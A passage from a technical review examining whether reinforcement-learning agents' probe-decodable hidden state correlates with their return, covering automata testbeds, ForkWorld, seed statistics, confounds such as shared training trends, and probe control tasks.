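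There were 106 perception gaps, 21 planning gaps and 26 machines with both a decodable state and good control. Only 2 of the 106 perception gaps came with a competence of 0.85 or more. These figures can be arranged to show how return and recovery relate:

| | Recovery of at least 0.5 | Recovery below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of at least 0.85 | 26 machines | 2 machines |
| Competence below 0.85 | 21 machines | 104 machines |

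The theorems predict that when an agent controls a machine well, any state the task makes necessary will be decodable. Of the 28 machines that agents controlled well, 26 had a decodable state, compared with 21 of the 125 that they controlled badly. The correlation between good control and decodability, each classified as yes or no, is about 0.64.

The two exceptions need not contradict the theorems, because a random machine can have states that a good player doesn't have to tell apart. Allchin tested for this by merging states with the same value and the same best actions at every remaining horizon, and no classification changed. But the test is conservative, because it keeps two states separate if they differ at any horizon, even if the agent seldom faces that horizon and the same action is best whenever the choice matters.

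Most of the perception gaps occurred on permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so no symbol erases the past. Parity is an example, because 1 swaps even and odd while 0 leaves them unchanged. The task for k = 2 also has two states, but its state is just the last digit, so each new symbol erases the past and the agent only has to remember one step. Of the 103 permutation automata in the sample, 86 had perception gaps, as did 20 of the 50 other machines, so the structure helps predict perception gaps but does not explain all of them. Allchin deliberately oversampled difficult machines, so these proportions don't apply to random machines in general.

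The classification is fairly robust. A nonlinear probe found 103 of the 106 gaps. When Allchin moved the recovery threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the number of gaps ranged from 86 to 116. On random play instead of the agents' own episodes, the linear probe found 112 gaps and flagged 93 of the 103 permutation automata.

The 2 × 2 table is the best support for the graded claim in this testbed, but it compares machines rather than runs. A machine with an average recovery of 0.4 might have two runs where the state is perfectly decodable and three where it can't be decoded at all. Difficult machines could also lower both measures without either affecting the other, as larger mazes did for Pasukonis and colleagues.

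A successful agent can hold information that a linear probe decodes poorly. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained agents on a T-Maze in which symbols called runes change what the cue means. An Invert rune switches the correct arm, a SkipNext rune cancels the next rune, and a RepeatPrev rune repeats the last one that took effect. For each of three seeds, the agent succeeded in all 300 fresh episodes. Yet a linear probe on the agents' recurrent memory decoded whether the cue was currently inverted with a balanced accuracy of only 0.70, and whether a skip was pending with 0.64. The corresponding recoveries of 0.40 and 0.28 would count as perception gaps by Allchin's threshold.

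An agent can't handle the next rune correctly without information about whether to skip it, but that information may be stored in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, the network could store the original cue and the currently correct arm, which differ exactly when the cue is inverted.

### Low return with and without the state

Low return is harder to interpret because agents can fail in very different ways. In the task ends_with_1000, where the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1000, the probe gap is 0.62 but competence is only 0.41. Allchin built mined_ean, a machine with 20 states and 10 symbols, from software that checks the final digit of product barcodes. In that task, competence is 0.82 below the optimum and the probe gap is 0.03. Both agents perform badly, but the first network holds a decodable state, while the second holds none that the probe can detect.

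In the supervised check for mined_ean, the network could not predict the state well with 10,000 training samples, which would have suggested that it lacked the capacity. With 104,000 samples, its accuracy was 1.00. Whether a failure counts as a perception gap can therefore depend on how much training data the supervised check uses.

Training may also explain less of the high probe score on ends_with_1000 than it seems to. The machine's state depends only on the last few symbols, so the reservoir effect alone might make it decodable. Only a comparison with an untrained network could rule this out.

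Across Allchin's suite of 15 hand-picked and mined tasks, larger reward shortfalls tend to go with smaller probe gaps, as the graded claim predicts, but the relation is weak (rank correlation −0.29). Among the nine tasks with a shortfall of at least 0.25, probe gaps range from 0.03 to 0.65, so one cannot tell from poor performance alone whether an agent's state is decodable.

The relation is weak partly because probe gaps have different ceilings on different tasks, and these differences can be larger than the effect of learning. For k = 2 the agents reach 0.97 of the optimum with a probe gap of 0.26, while on ends_with_1000 they reach 0.41 with a gap of 0.62. The gap of 0.26 is close to the maximum for a two-state task on the agents' own episodes. Recovery corrects for these ceilings, which may be one reason the random machines show a clearer relation. The other reason is that Allchin chose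 the suite to include tasks where reward and state diverge.

### ForkWorld

In Allchin's testbed, an agent with perfect memory always knows the state. In ForkWorld, the gridworld of Yamin and colleagues, the agent has to discover whether its "up" and "down" actions have swapped effects. A short corridor leads to a fork, with one endpoint three cells above it and another three cells below. The agent observes its position and which endpoint is its goal. The actions are swapped in half of all episodes, and the agent isn't told which version, or domain, it is in. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct endpoint and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.01 for each step.

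An agent with memory can solve the task every time by pressing "up" or "down" at the fork and observing which way it moves. If it has entered the wrong arm, it goes back and takes the other one, which adds only two steps. Yamin and colleagues trained six kinds of agent by Q-learning for 5,000 episodes, with eight seeds each. They then fitted linear probes to decode the domain from the activations at the fork, separately for the first visit in an episode and for later visits.

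| Agent | Success rate | Domain probe, first visit | Domain probe, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, positions only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Told the domain, no memory | 1.00 | – | – |
| Told the domain, recurrent | 0.78 | – | – |

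First-visit accuracy is at chance because the agent has only moved horizontally so far, and horizontal moves work the same way in both domains.

On later visits, the domain can be decoded almost perfectly from the recurrent agents' memory, but the agents still fail in about a quarter of episodes. ForkWorld is deterministic and the agents always took their highest-rated action during testing, so each training run either always succeeds or always fails for a given goal and domain. The recurrent agent that also receives its past actions succeeded in 25 of 32 combinations of seed, goal and domain. If the seven failures were scattered at random over the seeds, the standard error of its success rate would be about 0.07. Yamin and colleagues report 0.12, so a few training runs probably account for most of the failures.

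The domain was apparently just as decodable in the failed runs. This agent's later-visit accuracy is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.00, so every run in the average must have scored nearly perfectly. Lack of domain information also doesn't explain the failures. A recurrent agent given the domain from the start did no better, at 0.78, while a network without memory that was given the domain succeeded every time. Recurrent Q-learning seems to have had trouble with planning, that is, with turning the information into reliable behaviour within 5,000 episodes.

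However, the later visits are an unusual sample. An agent that guesses right at the fork goes straight to its goal and never comes back, so later visits come from episodes in which the agent entered the wrong arm and turned round, or hesitated at the fork. An agent that shuttles back and forth until time runs out, 50 steps later, can account for many of them. The probe results don't cover agents that walk directly to the wrong endpoint, because those agents make no later visits.

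The sampling also allows a probe to succeed without decoding any memory of the domain. The agent's first move at the fork depends only on the goal, because nothing else differs at that point. For each goal, that move is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so an agent that makes at most one wrong turn returns to the fork in only one domain. If it always tries "up" first, for example, it returns when the goal is up and the actions are swapped, or when the goal is down and they are normal. A probe can therefore decode the domain from the goal, which is part of the agent's observation.

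Probe accuracy stayed at 0.50 for the agent without memory, but this doesn't exclude the problem for the other agents. The agent without memory mostly stayed at the fork in both domains, which broke the link between goal and domain. Cross-validation doesn't exclude the problem either, because the world is deterministic and the 800 greedy episodes include only four distinct ones, so the probe's test data repeat its training data. Choosing the agent's first move at random would fix both problems, because the agent would return to the fork under every combination of goal and domain.

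Yamin and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the next cell from the agent's activations and its action at the fork. The decoder's error was 0.33 for the agent that sees the last three observations, 0.28 for the recurrent agent with actions and 0.17 for the one without. The most successful of the three agents had the highest error, but one third is the lowest error possible for an agent that solves the task efficiently. For each goal, such an agent visits the fork three times in total across the two domains. Its first visits in the two domains look identical but lead to different cells, so any decoder gets one of the three wrong. Lower errors require extra visits to the fork, or sideways moves there that are easy to predict, so the decoder's accuracy partly measures how much an agent wanders.

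### What a handful of seeds can establish

The graded claim would gain most from a correlation between return and recovery over runs that differ only in their seed. A correlation from few runs is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval is to transform the correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n runs. One then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and transforms back. For an observed correlation of 0.8, this gives:

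| Runs | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

With five seeds, as in most of the studies above, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with no relation. Testing each run on more episodes makes its scores more precise, but neither that nor probing more checkpoints adds runs.

The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, but training runs often fall into groups. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) shows the final return of 50 seeds for each method. In a simulated gene-therapy task, one method produced a dense cluster of low returns and a broad range of higher ones, a difference that an average would have hidden. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some seeds solved a set of equations while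 others, with identical code and data, got stuck in short cycles of actions.

When runs either succeed or fail, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of failures than on the correlation. Suppose that two of five runs fail and have the two lowest probe scores. This would happen by chance one time in ten, so even a perfect separation is weak evidence. The chance is 1 in 8 with one failure among eight runs, and 1 in 252 with five failures among ten. The study of equation solving found a similar limit for success rates alone. A change to the training method raised the number of successful runs from 3 of 5 to 6 of 8, which is far from statistically significant, and the study estimates that at least 20 seeds per group would be needed to establish such a difference.

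Measurements of competence can be noisy too. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports evaluation success ranging from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds of one training setup. The run with the highest success late in training, 0.68, reached only 0.53 in evaluation, while another went from 0.31 to 0.59. Noise in the competence estimate will make its correlation with a probe score closer to zero than the true correlation.

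Some studies have no failed runs to compare. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, all five agents reached their goal in every test episode. Other studies compare runs that differ in more than their seed. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and the number of steps an agent needs to reach 80 per cent success, so agents with more decodable states tended to learn faster. But it pools agents with different learning methods and numbers of training images. Using more images lowered probe accuracy and slowed learning, which may explain part of the correlation.

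The spread between seeds in *CORA* is consistent with runs that had poor returns also having poor probe scores. Over five seeds, its comparison agent had an average return of 76.0 per cent (standard deviation 16.1) and an average probe accuracy of 79.3 per cent (standard deviation 16.2). For the agent that *CORA* introduces, both averages are above 95 per cent and both standard deviations are below 3. However, *CORA* doesn't report return and probe accuracy for each seed. The probe also reads the memory at the very end of the episode, when the agent has already walked to one of the two objects. If the memory contains the agent's choice, the probe can be right about as often as the agent was, so probe accuracy would match return even if the agent had been guessing.

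*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trained eight seeds per setting to imitate an expert in a T-Maze, using a memory made of discrete codes, and checked whether each seed's memory was sufficient. Most of the sufficient seeds stored exactly as many bits as the cue contains, and several kept an additional 0.1 to 0.5 bits. This is far less than the 5 bits or more in the networks of Lambrechts and colleagues, which supports the idea that the surplus in those networks came from how they were trained and not from the maze. The agents only imitated an expert, so these results don't relate information to reward.

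Allchin reports both probe accuracy and agent competence by seed for reinforcement learning runs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For each of the three runs that Allchin probed, the table compares the highest-reward checkpoint with the last one probed. Chance accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.20.

| Run | Best checkpoint: competence | Best checkpoint: probe | Last checkpoint: competence | Last checkpoint: probe |
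|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In two of the three runs, the state was easier to decode after performance had collapsed than when it was at its best. Over all 11 trained checkpoints, the correlation between competence and probe accuracy is about 0.08. Three runs are too few to rule out a relation, and a pretrained model that already encodes much of the state is a poor test of whether models learn to encode it from reward.

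The 153 random machines could provide a much better test, with 765 runs that each have their own return and recovery. Subtracting each machine's average from the scores of its five runs would remove differences in difficulty between machines and leave only differences between seeds. If all the machines contributed, a correlation of 0.8 in the remaining scores would have an interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.83. In practice the interval would be wider, because on many machines all five runs may have failed in the same way.

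## What else could make probe accuracy and return rise together?

A correlation between return and probe accuracy supports the graded claim only if nothing else explains it. Both may grow with training time without affecting each other. A better optimizer or an easier task may also raise both. Skilled agents visit different states from unskilled ones, which changes the accuracy a probe can reach. Some of that accuracy may also come from the probe rather than the agent. Researchers have tested some of these explanations well, but have hardly tested the effect of training time.

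### Two rising curves

Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints. The statistician Udny Yule described a version of this problem in 1926 and called it "nonsense correlation". *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) explains that two independent random walks often have a large positive or negative correlation, so the coefficient can't test whether they are independent. Other coefficients don't solve the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies it for rank correlations, and *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies it for distance correlation, a measure designed to detect dependence of any form. The second paper cites simulations of 1,000 pairs of independent 500-step walks in which distance correlations were substantial. Training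 curves are more prone to the problem than random walks because return and probe accuracy usually both drift upwards.

Suppose that four runs differ only in their seed. Each cell of the table gives a run's competence, then its recovery.

| Run | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.7 |
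| C | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| D | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

Within each run the correlation is 1, and over all 16 points it is 0.83, about as high as the pooled figure for the 50-step maze. But at any single checkpoint it is zero. At the last checkpoint, for example, the two runs with a competence of 0.9 have recoveries of 0.9 and 0.7, and so do the two runs with a competence of 0.7. Once we know how long a run has trained, knowing its competence doesn't help us predict its recovery.

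Comparing runs at the same checkpoint therefore controls for training time. To use all the checkpoints at once, one can subtract the average over runs at each checkpoint from both probe accuracy and return, then correlate the remainders. None of the training studies discussed so far reports this correlation. Lambrechts and colleagues come closest when they observe that, at any given point in training on the 50-step maze, the recurrent cells with higher returns also had more information about the belief. Their comparison holds training time fixed but varies the architecture.

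Two results show that training time can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments with irrelevant variables, information about those variables fell while return rose. When Allchin trained A2C agents for five times as long, the probe gap rose on mod_3, where the agents were learning the task, but stayed near zero on parity, where return didn't improve.

Comparing seeds at the same checkpoint controls for training time but not for how fast each run learns. If a lucky starting point helps a network learn everything faster, that run will be ahead in both return and probe accuracy even if neither depends on the other. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes the representation directly.

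### Optimizers, architectures and tasks

Anything that differs between agents and affects both probe accuracy and return can make them correlate, such as the optimizer. When Allchin replaced A2C with PPO, competence and the probe gap both rose on each task. PPO may have helped the networks encode the state, which then improved control, or it may have improved memory and action choice separately.

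Changing the task can also raise both probe accuracy and return. Allchin added a "hold" action, which leaves the state unchanged, to mod_5, the version of the remainder task that divides by 5. An agent that has reached an accepting state can then stay there on every step it controls. Average competence rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27, although the increase in the probe gap is uncertain with three seeds. The hold action made control easier whatever the network encoded, so pooling agents from the task with and without the hold action would exaggerate how much their returns depended on encoding the state.

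Pooling agents from different mazes can even reverse a correlation. Suppose three agents in a small maze have competences of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and recoveries of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Three agents in a large maze have competences of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 and recoveries of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Within each maze the correlation is −1, so the better agents encode less. Across all six agents the correlation is 0.96, because the large maze lowers both measures.

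Such a reversal within groups is called Simpson's paradox, and it occurs with real networks. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) tests two measures, computed from a network's weights, as predictors of test accuracy. Among networks of the same depth, one measure consistently rose with accuracy and the other consistently fell as accuracy rose. In one of the contest's tasks, pooling networks of different depths clearly reversed both trends.

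Pooling the recurrent cells had milder effects in the maze and mountain experiments, and these went in both directions. In Varying Mountain Hike, the pooled linear correlation is higher than that of most single cells, but in the 100-step maze it is lower than that of four of the five. Lambrechts and colleagues also report a coefficient for each cell, which rules out architecture as the only source of the correlation, though each coefficient still includes the time trend.

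Allchin's 153 random machines can be used to check whether task difficulty explains the association between control and decodability. Agents found it harder to learn the state and to earn reward on permutation automata, which never merge two states. If this property explained the whole association, the association should disappear within each class of machine. Allchin reports that both machines with good control but low recovery are outside the permutation class, which gives the following counts.

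| Machines | Decodable state, competence at least 0.85 | Decodable state, competence below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation automata | 9 of 9 | 8 of 94 |
| All others | 17 of 19 | 13 of 31 |

The correlation between good control and a decodable state is about 0.70 for permutation automata and 0.47 for the others, compared with 0.64 overall. Mixing the two classes therefore doesn't fully explain the association. Machines within a class still differ, for example in how many states they have, and any of these differences could affect both measures.

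### Where the agent goes

The mutual information between memory and belief depends partly on the agent's behaviour. Let h be the memory state and b the belief. Then

I(h; b) = H(b) − H(b | h) ≤ H(b)

H(b) is the entropy of the beliefs that occur in the agent's episodes, and H(b | h) is the uncertainty that remains about the belief once the memory state is known. An agent that always has the same belief scores zero however good its memory is, because there are no different beliefs to distinguish.

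In the 50-step maze, a perfect agent's information is limited to log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. An agent that wanders among the first four cells visits only eight states across the two layouts, so its information can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose this agent has a perfect memory from the start and training only teaches it to walk to the junction. Its measured information would rise from 3 to 6.67 bits as its return rose, even though its memory hadn't improved.

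This limit also affects how to interpret the finding that no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximal return. Holding 5 bits requires visiting at least 2⁵ = 32 states, so agents that stay near the start must have less than that. The limit explains why agents that don't travel far have little information, but not why the successful ones have so much, since an agent can visit every cell and remember only the cue.

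One correction is to divide the information by the entropy of the states visited. The wandering agent with 3 bits would then score 1, while the best trained agents in the 50-step maze, with about 6.5 bits, would score 0.97. In the 100-step maze, where the limit is log₂ 202 = 7.66 bits, the best estimates were around 7.0 bits, or 0.91 of the limit. Lambrechts and colleagues compare their best agents with these limits but do not apply the correction to the rest of training.

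They used off-policy histories instead. At each stage of training, they generated new episodes with the current GRU network, taking a fraction ε of the actions from the exploration policy, for six values of ε from 0 to 1. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory states and the beliefs in those episodes. The training did not change.

The most useful case is ε = 1, where the exploration policy chooses every action. The network doesn't affect which states are visited, so their distribution is the same at every checkpoint and the entropy limit stays fixed. In the mazes, this policy moves right half the time and in each of the other three directions one time in six. It advances a third of a cell per step on average, and the 50-step maze allows 150 steps, so a typical episode covers much of the corridor.

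Information about the belief rose during training under all six policies, including the fully random one, so a change in the states visited can't explain the whole increase. Lambrechts and colleagues give two reasons why the networks' memory also works on histories that their own behaviour didn't produce. Predicting values usually requires more information than choosing the best action, and the networks had learned from varied histories because they explored during training.

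Information also decreased as ε increased. In the maze, this may be because an agent that walks straight ahead can work out its position by counting steps, whereas a random walker has to track moves in both directions and collisions with walls. The check covers only the GRU, and its results are curves rather than correlations. It also does not control for the time trend, since information that rises under a fixed policy still rises with training.

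Allchin applied a similar control to the random machines by freezing the trained networks and probing them on random play. Of the 106 machines with a perception gap on the agents' own episodes, 102 still had one. Ten other machines showed a gap only on random play, and Allchin concludes that the agents' narrower range of situations had inflated their probe scores. The agents had visited at least 93 per cent of the states on average, so the difference came from how often they visited each state rather than from states they never saw.

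For the counting task mod_5, average recovery fell from 0.48 on the agents' own episodes to 0.26 on random play, so nearly half of the measured recovery depended on the agents' behaviour. The on-policy score may have been inflated, or the network may track the state well only in histories like those it meets when it acts. The second explanation is compatible with the graded claim, because an agent needs an accurate memory only in the situations that its own actions bring about. Reporting both scores is therefore better than replacing one with the other.

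### Clues in observations and actions

A memory state usually contains traces of the current observation, so a probe may succeed without finding any memory of the past. Conditional mutual information corrects for this by measuring what memory state h and observation o together reveal about hidden variable z, minus what the observation reveals alone:

I(h; z | o) = I(h, o; z) − I(o; z)

In the 50-step maze the correction is small, because the current observation supplies only about 0.3 of the 6.67 bits about the state. It could matter more in the mountain tasks, where each observation is a noisy altitude reading. The amount of information altitude gives about position can change as the agent learns to climb. Lambrechts and colleagues did not subtract this information, so part of the rise in their mountain tasks could come from the current observation.

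A simple version of the control fits one probe to the observation and another to the observation and memory state together, then compares them on new episodes. A stricter version replaces the latest observation with the last few observations and actions, which tests whether the memory state contains information that a short window would not supply.

The agent's actions can reveal the state too, as may have happened at the end of episodes in *CORA*. Probing halfway along the corridor avoids this if the agent walks the same way after either cue.

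In Allchin's parity task, competence could raise the probe score through the agent's behaviour, which is the reverse of the direction in the graded claim. Suppose a skilled agent makes the count even at every step it controls. Whether the current count is even or odd then depends only on the number of 1s since the agent last acted, so a probe can infer it from a short record of recent symbols. The same record would be useless for an unskilled agent, whose choices are unrelated to the count. Random play removes this clue because the symbols no longer depend on the state. The same mechanism may explain part of the fall in recovery on mod_5.

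### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe is a trained model, and a powerful one can learn a task that the network it probes has not learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early recurrent language model, to predict parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

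| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. For this task, fitting probes to fewer sentences also increased selectivity. Dropout, a common constraint that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably increase it.

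The table also shows that raw accuracy can mislead when comparing networks. Probes on the second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained layers and less accurate than probes on the first layer, yet they have the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and on the untrained layers rely more on recognising individual words. A comparison of agents could mislead in the same way if one agent's activations made it easier for a probe to memorise which answer goes with each situation.

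*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make a poor comparison task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe therefore does best on the control task purely by memorising each word's tag, so selectivity may subtract a kind of learning that real tagging doesn't involve.

Researchers have adapted the idea to agents and world models. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses probes to predict how much of a task remains, based on a robot policy's activations. It fits probes of increasing width to the true values and to shuffled ones, to see whether a larger probe gains more on the true values. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains its control probe on the simulator's true state with shuffled targets, then uses the same control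 error for every model. This control measures how well the probe can memorise in general, but it can't show whether one model's activations are easier to memorise from than another's.

Allchin also checks selectivity. After reinforcement learning on 8-step sequences of mod_5, probes on the 3-billion-parameter language model scored 0.30 to 0.43 above chance, with selectivity between 0.26 and 0.59, so they were decoding information about the state that they could not have memorised from arbitrary labels. Much of this information was present before the model received any reward, when probes already reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61 against a chance level of 0.20.

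A powerful probe can create a correlation with return if training makes the activations easier for it to exploit, for example by separating different situations more widely. If the probe's power raised every score by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change. Testing whether the activations became easier to exploit requires running the control task at every checkpoint and correlating return with selectivity.

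Subtracting the untrained network's score from every checkpoint of one run doesn't change the correlation within that run, because it removes the same number from each point. The subtraction matters more when comparing widths or architectures, since each has its own untrained baseline.

### A gap that came from the probe's sample size

The amount of data used to fit a probe can change a comparison between networks even if they encode a variable equally well. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how its own encoding of an image will change after an action. In the environment, TwoRoom, a point moves between two rooms through a door. A planner uses the network's predictions to choose actions that bring the point to a goal.

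Singh trained one network from the published configuration files and another after correcting four details that those files left out. During training, a linear probe measured how well each network's encoding revealed the point's position. The probe's R², the share of variance it explained, ranged from 0.992 to 0.997 for the first network and from 0.931 to 0.953 for the second, an apparent loss of about five percentage points.

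Singh then probed both networks on the same 4,000 held-out frames, using 80 per cent to fit the probe and the rest to test it. The scores were 0.9977 and 0.9971. With a nonlinear probe, both were 0.9994. Singh attributes the earlier gap to the probe used during training, which was fitted to far fewer frames. It was a ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the true position, h the network's activations and w the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights. With few frames, the sum of errors is small and the penalty dominates, so the probe keeps its weights too small to fit well.

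How much a shortage of data lowers probe accuracy depends on the encoding. The second network spread its activity over more directions, with an effective rank of 68 out of 192 compared with 19 for the first, which may have made it harder to fit a probe with little data. Singh also repaired a fault in both networks' normalisation layers before the final comparison, so the two measurements differed in more than the number of frames.

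The false gap also favored the network that was much worse at prediction, whose held-out loss was 36 times the other's. A researcher who relied on the training logs could have concluded that better world models encode position less well. Using the same number of frames and the same penalty for every network makes the comparison fairer, but Singh's result shows that this may not be enough. The probe should also have enough data that adding more no longer changes its score.

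Measurements of performance can also mislead. In three earlier runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified copy of the environment with 32-pixel images. The planner did worse than random actions, although the position probe had an R² of 0.99, because the copy's images were very different from the training images. Without knowing this, a reader could mistake the result for a planning gap. The choice of goals also affected measured performance. With the original developers' network on the same 50 episodes, the planner reached 84 per cent of goals when each goal was 25 frames ahead, but only 8 per cent when it was the episode's recorded target, even with three times as many steps. All of Singh's results come from single seeds, but variation between seeds can't explain these differences because they arose without any change to the network.

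### Giving the same program a different meaning

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) provides a more targeted control. Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters to write short programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples consisted of five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The training text never showed the robot's intermediate positions.

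At regular intervals in training, the researchers had the model write programs for new pairs of grids. They ran each partial program to find the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They then trained probes to predict these facts from the model's activations. The model learned by predicting text rather than from reward, so the share of correct programs is the closest equivalent to return.

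About 10 per cent of programs were correct during the first half of training, 25 per cent by three quarters of the way through, and 92.4 per cent at the end. Over the second half, the share of correct programs closely tracked probe accuracy, with an R² of 0.90 for a linear probe, 0.89 for a one-layer neural network and 0.82 for a two-layer one.

The first half contains a clear case of the problem with visited states. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program of nine commands to pick up a marker, whatever grids it saw. The robot never moved or turned, so the probes had almost nothing to predict. Probe scores were erratic and often high in this period, and reached their lowest point only when the model began to write more varied programs.

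Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model might store only the initial grids and a list of the commands so far. A probe could then learn the robot's rules from its own training data and work out the position from that list. An ordinary control task can't test this, because random labels have no rules for the probe to learn. So they changed what the commands meant while keeping the programs and activations the same. One version swapped left and right turns. The other reassigned every command, so that "move", for example, turned the robot left. They then trained new probes to predict the states the programs produced under the new rules.

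If the model stored only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones, since both sets of rules are about equally hard to learn. The table shows the geometric mean of probe accuracy over the three facts at the end of training.

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
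| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original rules, which is evidence that the activations encode the robot's actual state. The advantage over the swapped turns shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7 as the probe gets larger, probably because a larger probe can do more of the calculation itself. The advantage over the reassigned commands is larger for every probe but doesn't shrink steadily, at 10.1 points for the linear probe, 12.4 for the one-layer network and 6.2 for the two-layer one. The comparison with swapped turns also understates what the model encodes. Unless the robot meets an obstacle, its new path is a mirror image of the old one, so a probe can read the original state and reflect it.

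Subtracting the swapped-rule scores from the original ones also removed the misleadingly high values from early training, when the model wrote only a few different programs and probes learned both sets of rules equally well. In the second half of training, the advantage of the original rules grew as the model wrote more correct programs, with an R² of 0.87 for the linear probe and about 0.6 for the other two. The model's own encoding of the state therefore improved along with its performance. But these figures come from about ten checkpoints of one training run, and both quantities were rising, so the correlation could reflect a shared time trend.

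None of the reinforcement learning studies discussed so far used this control, but Allchin's machines would suit it well. One could record the symbols from random play, feed them to a second, equally complex machine that responds to each symbol differently, and train a new probe to predict the second machine's state from the original activations. If the agent's memory held only a list of recent symbols, the two machines' states should be about equally easy to decode. If the agent tracked its own machine, the probe for that machine should do better. Repeating the test for several seeds at the same checkpoint would show whether this advantage is larger in runs with higher returns.

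## Does changing the representation change the return?

Teaching an agent the hidden state can raise its return a lot if the task depends on that state and the agent hasn't learned it from reward alone. It makes little difference if the agent already tracks the state, or if something else limits its return. Editing an agent's activations can also change its actions in the way a probe predicts, but this works less consistently in agents trained on reward alone than in agents taught the state.

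Changing what a network encodes can rule out explanations that correlations can't. If researchers keep the task, optimizer and training budget the same, differences in those factors can't explain a change in return. Researchers can train the network to encode the state and measure its return. They can also leave the weights alone, edit the activations that encode the state, and check whether the agent acts as if the state had changed.

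If teaching an agent the state raises its return, that suggests missing information was limiting it. A lack of improvement doesn't contradict the graded claim, under which an agent can know the state and still act badly.

### Teaching a network to count

Allchin gave the agents in the hidden-machine testbed an extra output and trained it, alongside PPO, to predict the machine's true state (an auxiliary loss). The agents never receive the true state as an input, so they act on the same observations as agents trained on reward alone. The table gives results for remainders after division by k. The last column is the competence of the reward-only agents plus the reported gain.

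| k | Competence, reward only | Gain from the state loss | Competence with the state loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.89 |

The agents taught the state are close to optimal for every k up to 9. At k = 11, the loss removes about four fifths of the shortfall, and the probe gap rises from 0.19 to about 0.61. The tiny gains at k = 2 and k = 3 are little evidence for or against the graded claim, because those agents already encoded most of the state and had almost no return left to gain.

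These results are the clearest evidence in the testbed that poor state encoding was limiting return. PPO could evidently turn the state into good actions once the network encoded it.

### More informative observations and denser rewards

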